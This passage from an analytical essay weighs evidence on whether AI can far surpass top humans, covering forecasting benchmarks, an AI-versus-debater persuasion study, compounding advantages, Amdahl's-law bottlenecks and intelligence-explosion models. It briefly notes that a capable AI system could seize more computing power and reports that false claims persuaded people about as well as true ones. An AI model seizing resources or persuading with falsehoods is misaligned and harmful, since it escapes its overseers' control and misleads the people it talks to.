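Some AI forecasters have also made money. Hindustan Times reports that one of the developers behind the AI company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Traders there buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. With fair bets, the chance of turning $35 into that much is at most 1 in 55,000. But the result is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because a site with several hundred thousand reckless customers would produce a few such winners by luck alone, and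 this was only the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. According to a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, they could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. It generates *dataset questions* automatically from sources such as share prices and records of armed conflict, and takes *market questions* from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

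In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI had matched them on dataset questions in May. In July a system from Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions, which more often need judgement about unusual events. The main weakness of this comparison, which the institute acknowledged, is that the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024. The institute has to estimate how they would do on newer questions, and that estimate gets less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

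Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) said the claim of parity came with "huge asterisks". Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. The human forecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise. Some of the "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, could just as well be classed as dataset questions.

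Its most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying the market price. ForecastBench had shown models that price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with it at 0.994. A system that repeats a good market price will score well without any other information about the event. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench and concluded that frontier models add almost no information to a market price and that the amount has not increased with scale. It found that superforecasters did add information, though it had data from only one human round.

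Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but this is very weak evidence that superforecasters are better than the market, because if the correct probability was 92%, someone who always said 100% would still appear to beat the market 92% of the time. Good Judgment's broader claim that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions would be much better evidence, if the full record supports it.

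### Estimates of the ceiling

In 2010 Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. For American football, the model used only home advantage and each team's win-loss record. For films, it used the number of screens and the volume of web searches. According to Astral Codex Ten, the markets beat the models by only 3% for football and 6% for films. Reeves suggests that such models may already be close to the best anyone can do, with the remaining error coming from chaotic processes that nobody can model.

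The percentages refer to root mean squared error, which for probability forecasts is the square root of the Brier score. They are a poor measure of how much further forecasts could improve. The earlier forecaster who said 60% when the right probability was 70% expected a Brier score of 0.22, against 0.21 for the best possible forecaster. After taking square roots, the best possible forecaster's error is only 2.3% lower. So a 3% improvement could be all the improvement that was possible, or only a small part of it.

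Scott Alexander makes a similar point with the study's own numbers. Accounting for the teams' records as well as home advantage reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4. To him, an improvement half as large as the one from knowing how good the teams are doesn't sound negligible. He also argues that football is unusually hard to predict because the league keeps teams evenly matched with salary caps and drafts. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and repeated the test on games between winning and losing teams. The market's error was 13.0 and the model's was 13.5, so the market's lead was still below 4%.

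Guessing 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25. The Pros on Metaculus improve on that by 0.13, to about 0.12, while the football market improves on it by 0.04. Alexander takes this as evidence that the limit on forecasting football doesn't apply to geopolitics, and he is right. But the Pros' remaining 0.12 could still be entirely irreducible, in which case no forecaster could do better.

Alexander then makes three rough estimates of how good the best possible forecaster could be, using a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional forecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. To make each estimate more intuitive, he converts it into the average probability this forecaster would give to events that the market had put at 50% and that did happen.

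| Assumed size of the remaining improvement | Ceiling | Average forecast for events that happen | Equivalent sorting of 50% events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like that from simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% | half at 64%, half at 36% |
| Like that from professional forecasters to Samotsvety, a top forecasting team | 65 | 56% | half at 67%, half at 33% |
| Like the gap between the best chess players and machines | 85 | 62% | half at 74%, half at 26% |

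Alexander doesn't give the last column, but it follows from his numbers if the forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose she can divide the events the market puts at 50% into two equal groups, forecasting 64% for one and 36% for the other, and those percentages of each group happen. Among the events that happen, 64% come from the first group, so her average forecast for them is 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54%. Moving from 50% to 54% is therefore a larger improvement than it sounds, since her forecast for each event differs from the market's by 14 percentage points.

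The assumptions behind the estimates are weak, as Alexander largely admits. The first estimate assumes that the next improvement in forecasting will be as large as an earlier one, but there is no reason the two should match. The second gives Samotsvety a score of 50, 15 points above the professionals, and adds another 15 to reach a ceiling of 65. The 50 comes from the team's own published record, which Alexander describes as something of an advertisement, and one of his reviewers suggested 40 instead. With 40, the added step is only 5 points and the ceiling is 45.

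The chess estimate multiplies the same gap between Samotsvety and the professionals by three, so it would also fall a long way. It also relies on pawn handicaps, which vary with the time on the clock and the machine's skill at provoking mistakes. Chess involves no chance, so we can't use it to estimate how much of the error in geopolitical forecasts is irreducible.

All three estimates add a positive step to the performance of top humans, so they can't come out at "no improvement" and don't test the shared-limit view. They do show that the two sides may be closer than they seem. Alexander would be excited by a forecaster who could move a 50% market to 54%, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor might not call that a meaningful advantage. They would probably have to if the forecaster could move it to 62%. Alexander puts the chance that AI systems will get far beyond top humans at about 70%.

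Better evidence might come from mistakes that people and machines share. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. Events with a 5% chance do happen, and some experts attribute the whole series of errors to correlated bad luck. If it wasn't luck, the best human forecasters of AI progress were some distance from the limit of possible accuracy, even though the AI systems agreed with them.

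### Parity fits more than one view

If the best possible forecaster is no better than a good human team, AI systems will improve until they match the team and then stop. If much better forecasting is possible, they still have to pass the human level on the way up. Parity in 2026 is therefore expected under both the shared-limit view and the broad-advantage view, and only the trend after parity can distinguish them.

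It is too early to tell whether the bot team has stopped gaining on the Pros, because the trend depends on the starting date. The team gained about 19 points on the Pros between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, or roughly two a month. At that pace it should have been about seven points ahead by the summer, but it was level, which suggests a plateau. Measured from the third quarter of 2024, however, the bots had gained only about half a point a month, and the summer result fits that trend almost exactly. Wilson finds the change between spring and summer too small to distinguish from chance.

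Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its Pro Forecasters by mid-2027. If that doesn't happen, the reason may be that AI systems copy market prices, rather than that the remaining error is irreducible. Systems that copy prices will level off at the market's accuracy, no matter how far that is from the best possible accuracy.

Some human forecasters use AI themselves. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he treats the company's system like another professional forecaster who helps him improve his predictions. If everyone on the human team does this, the gap between the team and the machines could stay near zero while both get much better. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help, so they might count that as a success for their view. To find out whether the human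 team's accuracy came mostly from AI, researchers would also need to test a team that doesn't use it.

Some of the obstacles facing AI forecasters look temporary. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, reports that they can't read some web pages that people can, are sometimes too confident and occasionally misapply the rules of probability. People also make the last two mistakes. A system that loses points because it can't open a web page still has room to improve before it reaches the limit of what anyone can know. The same forecaster describes Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and says AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

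The narrow-region view is also consistent with parity, because AI has matched expert humans on questions that resolve within months. "The AI Forecasting Agenda" lists kinds of questions where this success may not carry over. One is conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, and experts there still thought in November 2026 that top superforecasters were better. Another is forecasts over decades, for which there is almost no record to compare.

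Human and AI forecasters also differ greatly in price and speed, which the accuracy scores don't measure. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas one from the company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

### Persuasion against debaters and canvassers

AI is now more persuasive than expert humans, at least in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 members of the public and 18,978 conversations. They released the paper in June 2026 and have since revised it.

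In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The table shows the average change, in points, compared with the control group.

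| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the human side considerable help. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. Forty-three of them also had eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which may have been chance. (The lead in the coached debaters' row comes only from the experiment they took part in, where the AI did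 slightly better than its overall average.) None of the 275 people tested as persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also reduced the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups of people and AI systems, those that made more claims changed more minds.

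This result is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor because they argued that speed is irrelevant in most real-world tasks, and it mattered a great deal in text-based persuasion. But it also helps them, because at equal speed the AI's arguments were no better than a well-prepared person's, as the shared-limit view predicts. The experiment also left out the baseline Narayanan and Kapoor care about most, a team with simple tools. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to stop anyone from using AI-written text. If pasting had been allowed, a debater with a good file of prepared answers and a few colleagues to search it could perhaps have sent 300 words in seconds.

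When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the AI's remaining lead over them was 1.5 points.

### Acting against one's own interest

People give up nothing by changing a survey answer, so these three experiments don't test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interest. The fourth comes slightly closer. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

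A threefold difference is large, and the donations were real money. But Narayanan and Kapoor were unimpressed in 2025 by an earlier experiment in which an AI system tried to persuade people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. Their objection is stronger for a £1 donation. Someone who gives a pound to a children's charity has probably not acted against her interests in any sense that matters for safety, and may be glad she did it. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that the stakes were low and that results could differ for large donations or votes.

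In their data, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt they had been lied to, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. This is a worrying hint, because fraudsters succeed by making a harmful choice look like a good one, and people who can't tell true claims from false ones have little protection against that. Participants might be much more careful when their savings are at stake, but an experiment with a £1 donation can't test this.

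## When a small advantage produces a large difference in outcome

In 2026, AI systems were about as good as expert forecasters and, at equal speed, about as good as well-prepared debaters. Even if machines stay this close to the best people on most tasks, the hardness argument still depends on its fourth and fifth premises, both of which Gwern rejects. These are that a slightly better solution brings only a slightly greater reward, and that slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

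### Repeated contests

Suppose a saleswoman competes with a rival and has a 55% chance of winning each new customer. If the results are independent, she has about an 84% chance of winning more than half of 101 customers, and about a 99.9% chance of winning more than half of 1,001. Her expected lead grows in proportion to the number of customers, while the typical variation due to luck grows only in proportion to the square root of that number.

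She still wins only about 55% of the customers. Repetition makes her more likely to finish ahead but doesn't increase her share, so it matters most when something important depends on who finishes ahead, such as which of the two keeps her job.

Gwern applies this to chess. By the Elo formula, the engine Komodo should score 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If Komodo won 94% of games and lost the rest, it would lose only about one five-game match in 500. If the score instead came from 88 wins and 12 draws in every 100 games, Komodo would fail to win a match only by drawing all five games, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches.

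These figures assume that the results are independent. If the 101 customers belong to five trade associations of about 20 firms each, and every firm follows its association's recommendation, there are only five independent contests. The saleswoman's chance of winning most of the customers then falls from 84% to 59%. Repetition also gives an opponent time to learn. The Go program KataGo was superhuman in almost every position, but once researchers had found its weakness, they could beat it game after game.

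A small advantage can matter more when every step of a job has to succeed. Raising a worker's reliability from 99% to 99.9% per step raises her chance of completing a 100-step job without a mistake from 37% to 90%. Gwern suggests that careers and scientific output work somewhat like this, with several qualities multiplied together. Someone who is 10% better on each of seven such qualities would produce about twice as much.

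Real mistakes are less evenly spread than this model implies. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that the company's AI agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If mistakes were independent and equally likely in every hour, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, giving 21% instead of 35%. So failures seem to be concentrated in certain tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

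### Compounding

A stake that grows by 1% per period is about 145 times as large after 500 periods (1.01^500 ≈ 145). This takes five centuries if the period is a year, but only about two years if it is a trading day.

Gwern remarks that an edge of 1% a year in the stock market is worth a billionaire's fortune. Suppose two funds start with $1 billion each, and one earns 7% a year while the other earns 8%. After 30 years the second has almost $2.5 billion more, though it is only about a third larger than the first.

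Gains keep compounding only if the trader can reinvest them at the same rate of return. A trader who turned $1 million into $145 million in 500 days would, at the same rate, have $21 billion after 1,000 days and about $3 trillion after 1,500. Long before then, her own orders would move prices against her and other traders would copy her strategy.

The forum post *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* makes a similar point about companies. Even Apple and Google run into the limits of their markets. In its example, a firm that spends $10 million a year making widgets pays $5 million for a process that is 3% more efficient. The firm saves $300,000 a year, so it needs more than 16 years to recover the cost, and it never will if it pays more than 6% interest. A firm ten times as large would recover the cost in less than two years. An improvement to widely used software resembles the larger firm's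 case, because every copy can benefit from it.

Gwern's best example of diminishing returns with large consequences is the brain. A house mouse has about 284 times as many neurons as a fly, but hardly anyone would call it 284 times as intelligent. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats. Each extra neuron presumably added less intelligence than the one before, yet humans came to dominate the planet. This counts against premise 5, but human dominance also depended on large populations that passed on what they learned, and a person who grew up alone in a forest might not do much better than a cat.

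### Prizes that depend on rank

A horse that wins by a nose gets the same prize as one that wins by ten lengths. Elections, patents and many contracts work much the same way, so a slightly better competitor can win the whole prize.

How often a slightly better competitor wins depends on how much luck affects the result. Suppose two architects compete for a commission, and the judges score one's designs one point higher on average. If each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, the better architect wins about 53% of the time. If the standard deviation is half a point, she wins about 92% of the time. When outcomes are very noisy, a small advantage in skill helps little in a single contest, even if the winner takes everything.

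Gwern also argues that a shipping company would gain a major advantage by removing the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its planning, because its profits are only a few per cent of revenue. If a company with revenue of $100 million and costs of $97 million cuts its costs by 1%, its $3 million profit rises by about a third. But this only works if there is still 1% to save. By 2007, the best known tour of 1.9 million cities was already within 0.05% of the shortest possible length, and a saving of 0.05% would raise the company's profit by less than 2%. Any large saving would have to come from less well-defined parts of the business, such as predicting demand.

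The advantage also disappears if rivals can buy the same planning software. Competition then passes most of the savings on to customers, and the ranking doesn't change. A small lead wins a rank-based prize only if it lasts until the contest is decided.

### Speed and number

Another argument requires machines to be better than people only at speed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *speed superintelligence* as a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. He imagines a simulated human brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as a real one. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, although the thesis need not be better than a human student's. Bostrom distinguishes this from *collective superintelligence*, which consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform anything that exists today, and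 *quality superintelligence*, which is a mind much cleverer than any human's.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the main argument that AI systems could gain an advantage through their numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Because training a model takes far more computing power than running it, he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The figure depends on uncertain forecasts of how much computing power training would need, but even a hundredth as many copies would be a workforce of several million.

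Suppose an AI system is exactly as good as a competent tax adviser but works 50 times as fast. Twenty thousand copies could do the work of a million advisers, and people on ordinary incomes could get advice that only the rich can afford now. Tax authorities might have to rewrite the rules. Yet no copy would find a loophole that a competent human adviser couldn't find with enough time. So the shared-limit view could be right about every individual task, and AI could still change a great deal.

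Running many copies of a system can sometimes substitute for better reasoning, especially when answers are easy to check, because many attempts make up for a low chance of success on each. But if the system can't solve a problem at all, more copies won't help. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so their attempts won't be fully independent.

Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents are much better at saving time than at solving harder problems. If results grow as the number of agents raised to the power 0.5, doubling the results takes four times as many agents. With a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on large teams of agents points to logarithmic gains or worse, which would eventually grow more slowly than any of these. He admits there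 is less experimental data than he would like.

About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, roughly a century of continuous work for one agent. If they divided the work efficiently, using so many agents shortened the project from about a century to less than four days. But nobody knows how many of the agents were necessary. Nearly all of the results OpenAI published in October came from one agent answering one prompt, which suggests that many open problems didn't need a large team.

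### Bottlenecks

Speed helps less if part of the work can't go any faster. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed this out in 1967 about machines with many processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. This is known as Amdahl's law.

| Share of work that can't be sped up | Overall gain if the rest is 10 times as fast | Overall gain if the rest is 1,000 times as fast | Upper limit |
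|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

If 10% of the work can't be sped up, even infinitely fast machines make the whole job only ten times as fast. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* applies similar reasoning to AI research. Automating half of the tasks is roughly like doubling the staff, and automating 90% is like multiplying it by ten. Once AI can do every task, the limit is the supply of computers to run it. Automating the last few per cent of human work can therefore have a larger effect than all the automation before it.

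Software development provides the best evidence so far. In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Amdahl's law gives this result if coding was about 36% of the work and everything else took as long as before. Earlier figures from researchers at MIT and the Wharton School, reported in IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, suggest that the gain shrinks at each stage between writing code and releasing it. Developers who worked alongside AI agents produced 741% more lines of code and 65% more proposed changes, but only 20% more releases.

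Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. They found that AI agents increased the amount of code by 30%, with no statistically significant increase in finished features. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the average time to review and merge a change rose from 7.03 days to 10.48. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reports that the share of changes reviewers sent back for correction almost doubled. Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of the work, in this case review, takes as long as before. Here the extra code made review slower, so the result was worse than the law predicts.

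More releases may not bring more users. Xataka's *La IA ha hecho que jamás se hayan lanzado tantas apps* reports that research led by Mert Demirer found a sharp rise in the number of new mobile apps but no increase in downloads or purchases. A million copies of a competent programmer can write a million apps, but people will have no more time to use them.

Some of these bottlenecks may be temporary. Chen and Stratton expect the delay to shrink if AI-generated code improves enough to need less human checking, though they see no sign of this yet. AI systems wrote 23% of review comments at the end of their study, so they could take over much more of the reviewing. Demirer compares the situation to early electric factories, which gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when engineers redesigned factories around a separate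 motor for each workstation.

*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, an essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, divides software work into deciding, executing and delivering. It claims that AI shortens only the second stage and that better AI alone will not shorten the other two. This is plausible where a law or a customer requires human approval. But some of the delay in those stages exists because people don't yet trust machines' work, and more reliable machines could reduce it. A criminal group using AI also doesn't have to wait for anyone's approval.

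### Naam's 70% successor

Gwern quotes a calculation from Naam's original case against a sudden runaway. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

The 70% figure follows from assuming that designing a mind of intelligence I takes I² units of work, and that a designer of intelligence D does D units of work a year. If the human team has intelligence 1 and the AI system has intelligence 2, the system does two units of work in a year. That is enough to design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70% of the system's own intelligence.

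However, this gives the AI system less time than the team had. The team needed four years to design the system because, by the same rule, a mind of intelligence 2 takes four units of work. If the system also gets four years, it does eight units of work and designs a mind of intelligence 2.83, 41% better than itself. With four years for each generation, later minds reach 3.4, then 3.7, and approach 4 but never reach it. If each mind can improve the existing design instead of starting again, intelligence rises by half a unit a year with no upper limit.

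None of these versions produces a runaway, so Naam's main conclusion still holds. But Gwern objects that a runaway isn't necessary. The mathematician I. J. Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who made the idea of an intelligence explosion famous, never claimed that intelligence would grow without limit. The important question is how far above humans the process stops, and four times the original team's level could be very far above. Gwern also points out that an AI system could get a successor 100% as intelligent as itself by making a copy. And Naam's model holds computing power fixed, whereas a capable system could earn or seize more.

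### How strong the feedback is

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a standard equation from growth economics that makes the disagreement more precise:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ.

The left side is the growth rate of A, the efficiency of AI software. E is research effort and θ is a constant. When β is larger, improvements get harder to find more quickly. λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and lower if researchers get in one another's way, which *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* calls the "stepping on toes" effect.

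If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of computers, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. E then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. In the version of Naam's model where minds improve an existing design, β is 2 and λ is 1, so the growth rate halves each time intelligence doubles.

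Nobody knows the real values. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared past software progress with the growth in research effort behind it and concluded that software probably improves quickly enough for the feedback to overcome diminishing returns. Naam concluded the opposite in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September 2026, estimating that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

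Much of the dispute is about λ. Naam notes that Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which makes λ about 1.4. By contrast, he reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while each researcher ran only about 60% more experiments. But the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress, because experiments need separate computing power and a better-chosen experiment can be worth several others.

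Naam's position in 2026 is also quite far from the hardness argument's conclusion. He expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and he thinks machines are already superhuman at games and becoming so in formal mathematics. He doubts that superhuman performance will spread automatically to fields where machines can't check their own work, so he now holds something close to the narrow-region view.

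The strongest recent evidence against him comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it had little confidence in that conclusion.

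Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The benchmark index also consists of easily checked tasks, on which AI progress tends to be fastest. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also see AI progress accelerating, but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, prefers data on real research tasks. He finds that AI agents can handle, with an 80% success rate, tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

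Even if METR is right, a single doubling of speed does not mean that progress will run away. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought, includes cases where self-improvement only multiplies the speed of progress, or where the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these estimates very weak evidence, but they need not conflict with its figure of 1.9. By Amdahl's law, a company whose staff became 12 times as fast at about half the work, and no faster at the rest, would make progress roughly 1.9 times as fast.

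## Experiments that could tell the possibilities apart

Most of the evidence so far comes from contests, benchmarks and company reports that were not designed to test the hardness argument. Much of it, such as parity in forecasting, therefore fits more than one view of how far machines can surpass people. A better experiment would measure something for which those views imply different results.

### What each view predicts

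The three views aren't stated in numbers, so the table gives what seems the most natural reading of each. A *favoured* task is one with special structure or fast feedback, such as chess or a heuristic programming contest. An asterisk marks a prediction that two views share.

| Change | Type of task | Shared-limit view | Narrow-region view | Broad-advantage view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger instances | Favoured | Lead stays small | Lead grows* | Lead grows* |
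| Larger instances | Other | Lead stays small* | Lead stays small* | Lead grows |
| More computing power | Favoured | Lead soon levels off | Lead keeps growing* | Lead keeps growing* |
| More computing power | Other | Lead soon levels off* | Lead soon levels off* | Lead keeps growing |
| Further progress after parity with experts | Favoured | Little or no lead | Large lead* | Large lead* |
| Further progress after parity with experts | Other | Little or no lead* | Little or no lead* | Large lead |
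| Random sample of task families | All | Small lead on nearly all | Large lead on a minority | Large lead on most |

A result that matches two asterisked predictions can't distinguish between those two views. Testing only favoured tasks can produce evidence against a shared limit, but it can't distinguish the narrow-region view from the broad-advantage view. Testing only other tasks can't distinguish the narrow-region view from the shared-limit view. Telling all three views apart therefore requires both kinds of task, and the random sample in the last row is the only test that can do it by itself.

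### The share of the gap that a machine closes

If the experimenter knows the best possible score on a task, she can calculate how much of the distance between people and that score the machine covers:

share of gap closed = (machine − human) ÷ (optimum − human).

The result is 0 if the machine matches the people, 1 if it finds the best possible answer, and negative if it does worse than them. The formula also works when lower scores are better, as with route lengths, because both differences change sign.

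Suppose the task is to load a lorry with the most valuable goods that fit. The experiment could run like this:

1. The experimenter creates new loading problems, spends days of computing time finding the best load for each, and keeps the answers secret.
2. A human team and the machine get the same problems and an hour for each.
3. An independent program checks that every load fits and adds up its value.
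4. The experimenter calculates the share of the gap closed on each problem, and reports it alongside the size of the human gap.

If the best load is worth £10,000, the team's is worth £9,200 and the machine's is worth £9,800, the machine has closed £600 of the £800 gap, or 75%. On an easier problem, the team might reach £9,990 and the machine £9,996. The machine would then have closed 60% of a gap of only £10.

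The experimenter should also report how far humans fall short of the best answer. Unless both humans and machines are still far from it, a small machine lead doesn't support the claim that hardness holds machines back.

The measure is of little use when nobody knows the optimum. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve fitted 593 balls around a central one, beating the previous record of 592. The proven upper limit is 868, so the extra ball closed somewhere between 0.4% (1 ÷ 276) and all of the gap between the old record and the optimum.

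### Varying size and structure separately

The largest instances that people solve often have the most helpful structure, as industrial satisfiability problems do. If a machine did well on those, we wouldn't know whether it handled size well or merely exploited the structure.

An experimenter can tell the two apart by generating her own instances. She might make instances with 200, 400 and 800 switches, keeping the number of rules per switch constant. At each size, some instances would have switches in loosely connected groups, some would have more links between the groups, and some would have entirely random links. Programmers and an AI system would get the same number of hours to write a solver for each of the nine combinations of size and structure, and she would test the solvers on instances that neither side had seen. She would then repeat the test with ten times and then a hundred times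 as much computing power.

If the machine's lead grew with size on the grouped instances but disappeared on the random ones, that would fit the narrow-region view. A lead that also grew on the random instances would be surprising, and good evidence for a broader advantage. The lead can only show up at intermediate sizes, because both sides will find perfect answers to tiny instances and neither will make progress on enormous ones.

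To know the answer in advance, the experimenter can choose a secret setting of the switches and then add only random rules that this setting obeys. But these rules contain clues to the setting. A rule can name positions for three given switches in eight ways, and the secret setting breaks only one of them. In the other seven, each switch appears in its secret position four times and in the opposite position three times. With enough rules, a solver can therefore guess the secret setting quite well by counting which position of each switch appears more often. The experimenter has to balance the rules so that both positions appear equally often, or she may mistake an easy puzzle for a hard one.

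### Sampling tasks from real work

To estimate what share of useful work consists of favoured tasks, which generated puzzles can't show, researchers could ask several hundred people in randomly chosen jobs to record everything they do for a week. They would sample tasks from these records in proportion to the time each took, and publish the list before any machine attempted it. Experts would judge the results without knowing who had produced them. For decisions with delayed effects, such as hiring, the researchers would have to check again a year later.

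Researchers should report results for each task, not just an average. Suppose one machine closes 90% of the human gap on two of 20 tasks and none of it on the other 18, while another closes 9% on all 20. Both average 9%, but the first result fits the narrow-region view and the second fits the shared-limit view.

Two tests from the autumn of 2025 show how much results depend on the choice of tasks. OpenAI's GDPval used 1,320 tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations had based on their own work. Most of the tasks asked for documents, slides or spreadsheets. Expert judges rated the best model's output as good as or better than a professional's nearly half the time. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, used 240 projects that freelancers had completed, many involving video, audio or 3D design. The best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them.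 AI systems have improved a lot since then, and the two tests used different standards, but either result alone would have given a misleading idea of what AI could do.

### Choosing the human side

The best main baseline for testing the hardness argument is a skilled team with ordinary software but no AI. If the team could use the AI system being tested, the system's lead could vanish by definition, because the team could submit the system's answers unchanged. Comparing the system with people who have no tools would overstate its lead, because part of the lead would come from work that a spreadsheet could do. The experimenter can also test an unaided expert and a team with AI to find out how much of the gap the tools account for.

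The two sides should also have the same information, and neither should see the other's answers. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus hid its Pro Forecasters' predictions from the bots so that the bots couldn't copy them. The test should also compare the median of the superforecasters' forecasts with the median of equally many forecasts from AI systems. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* thought it a bit unfair to compare one language model with the median of many superforecasters.

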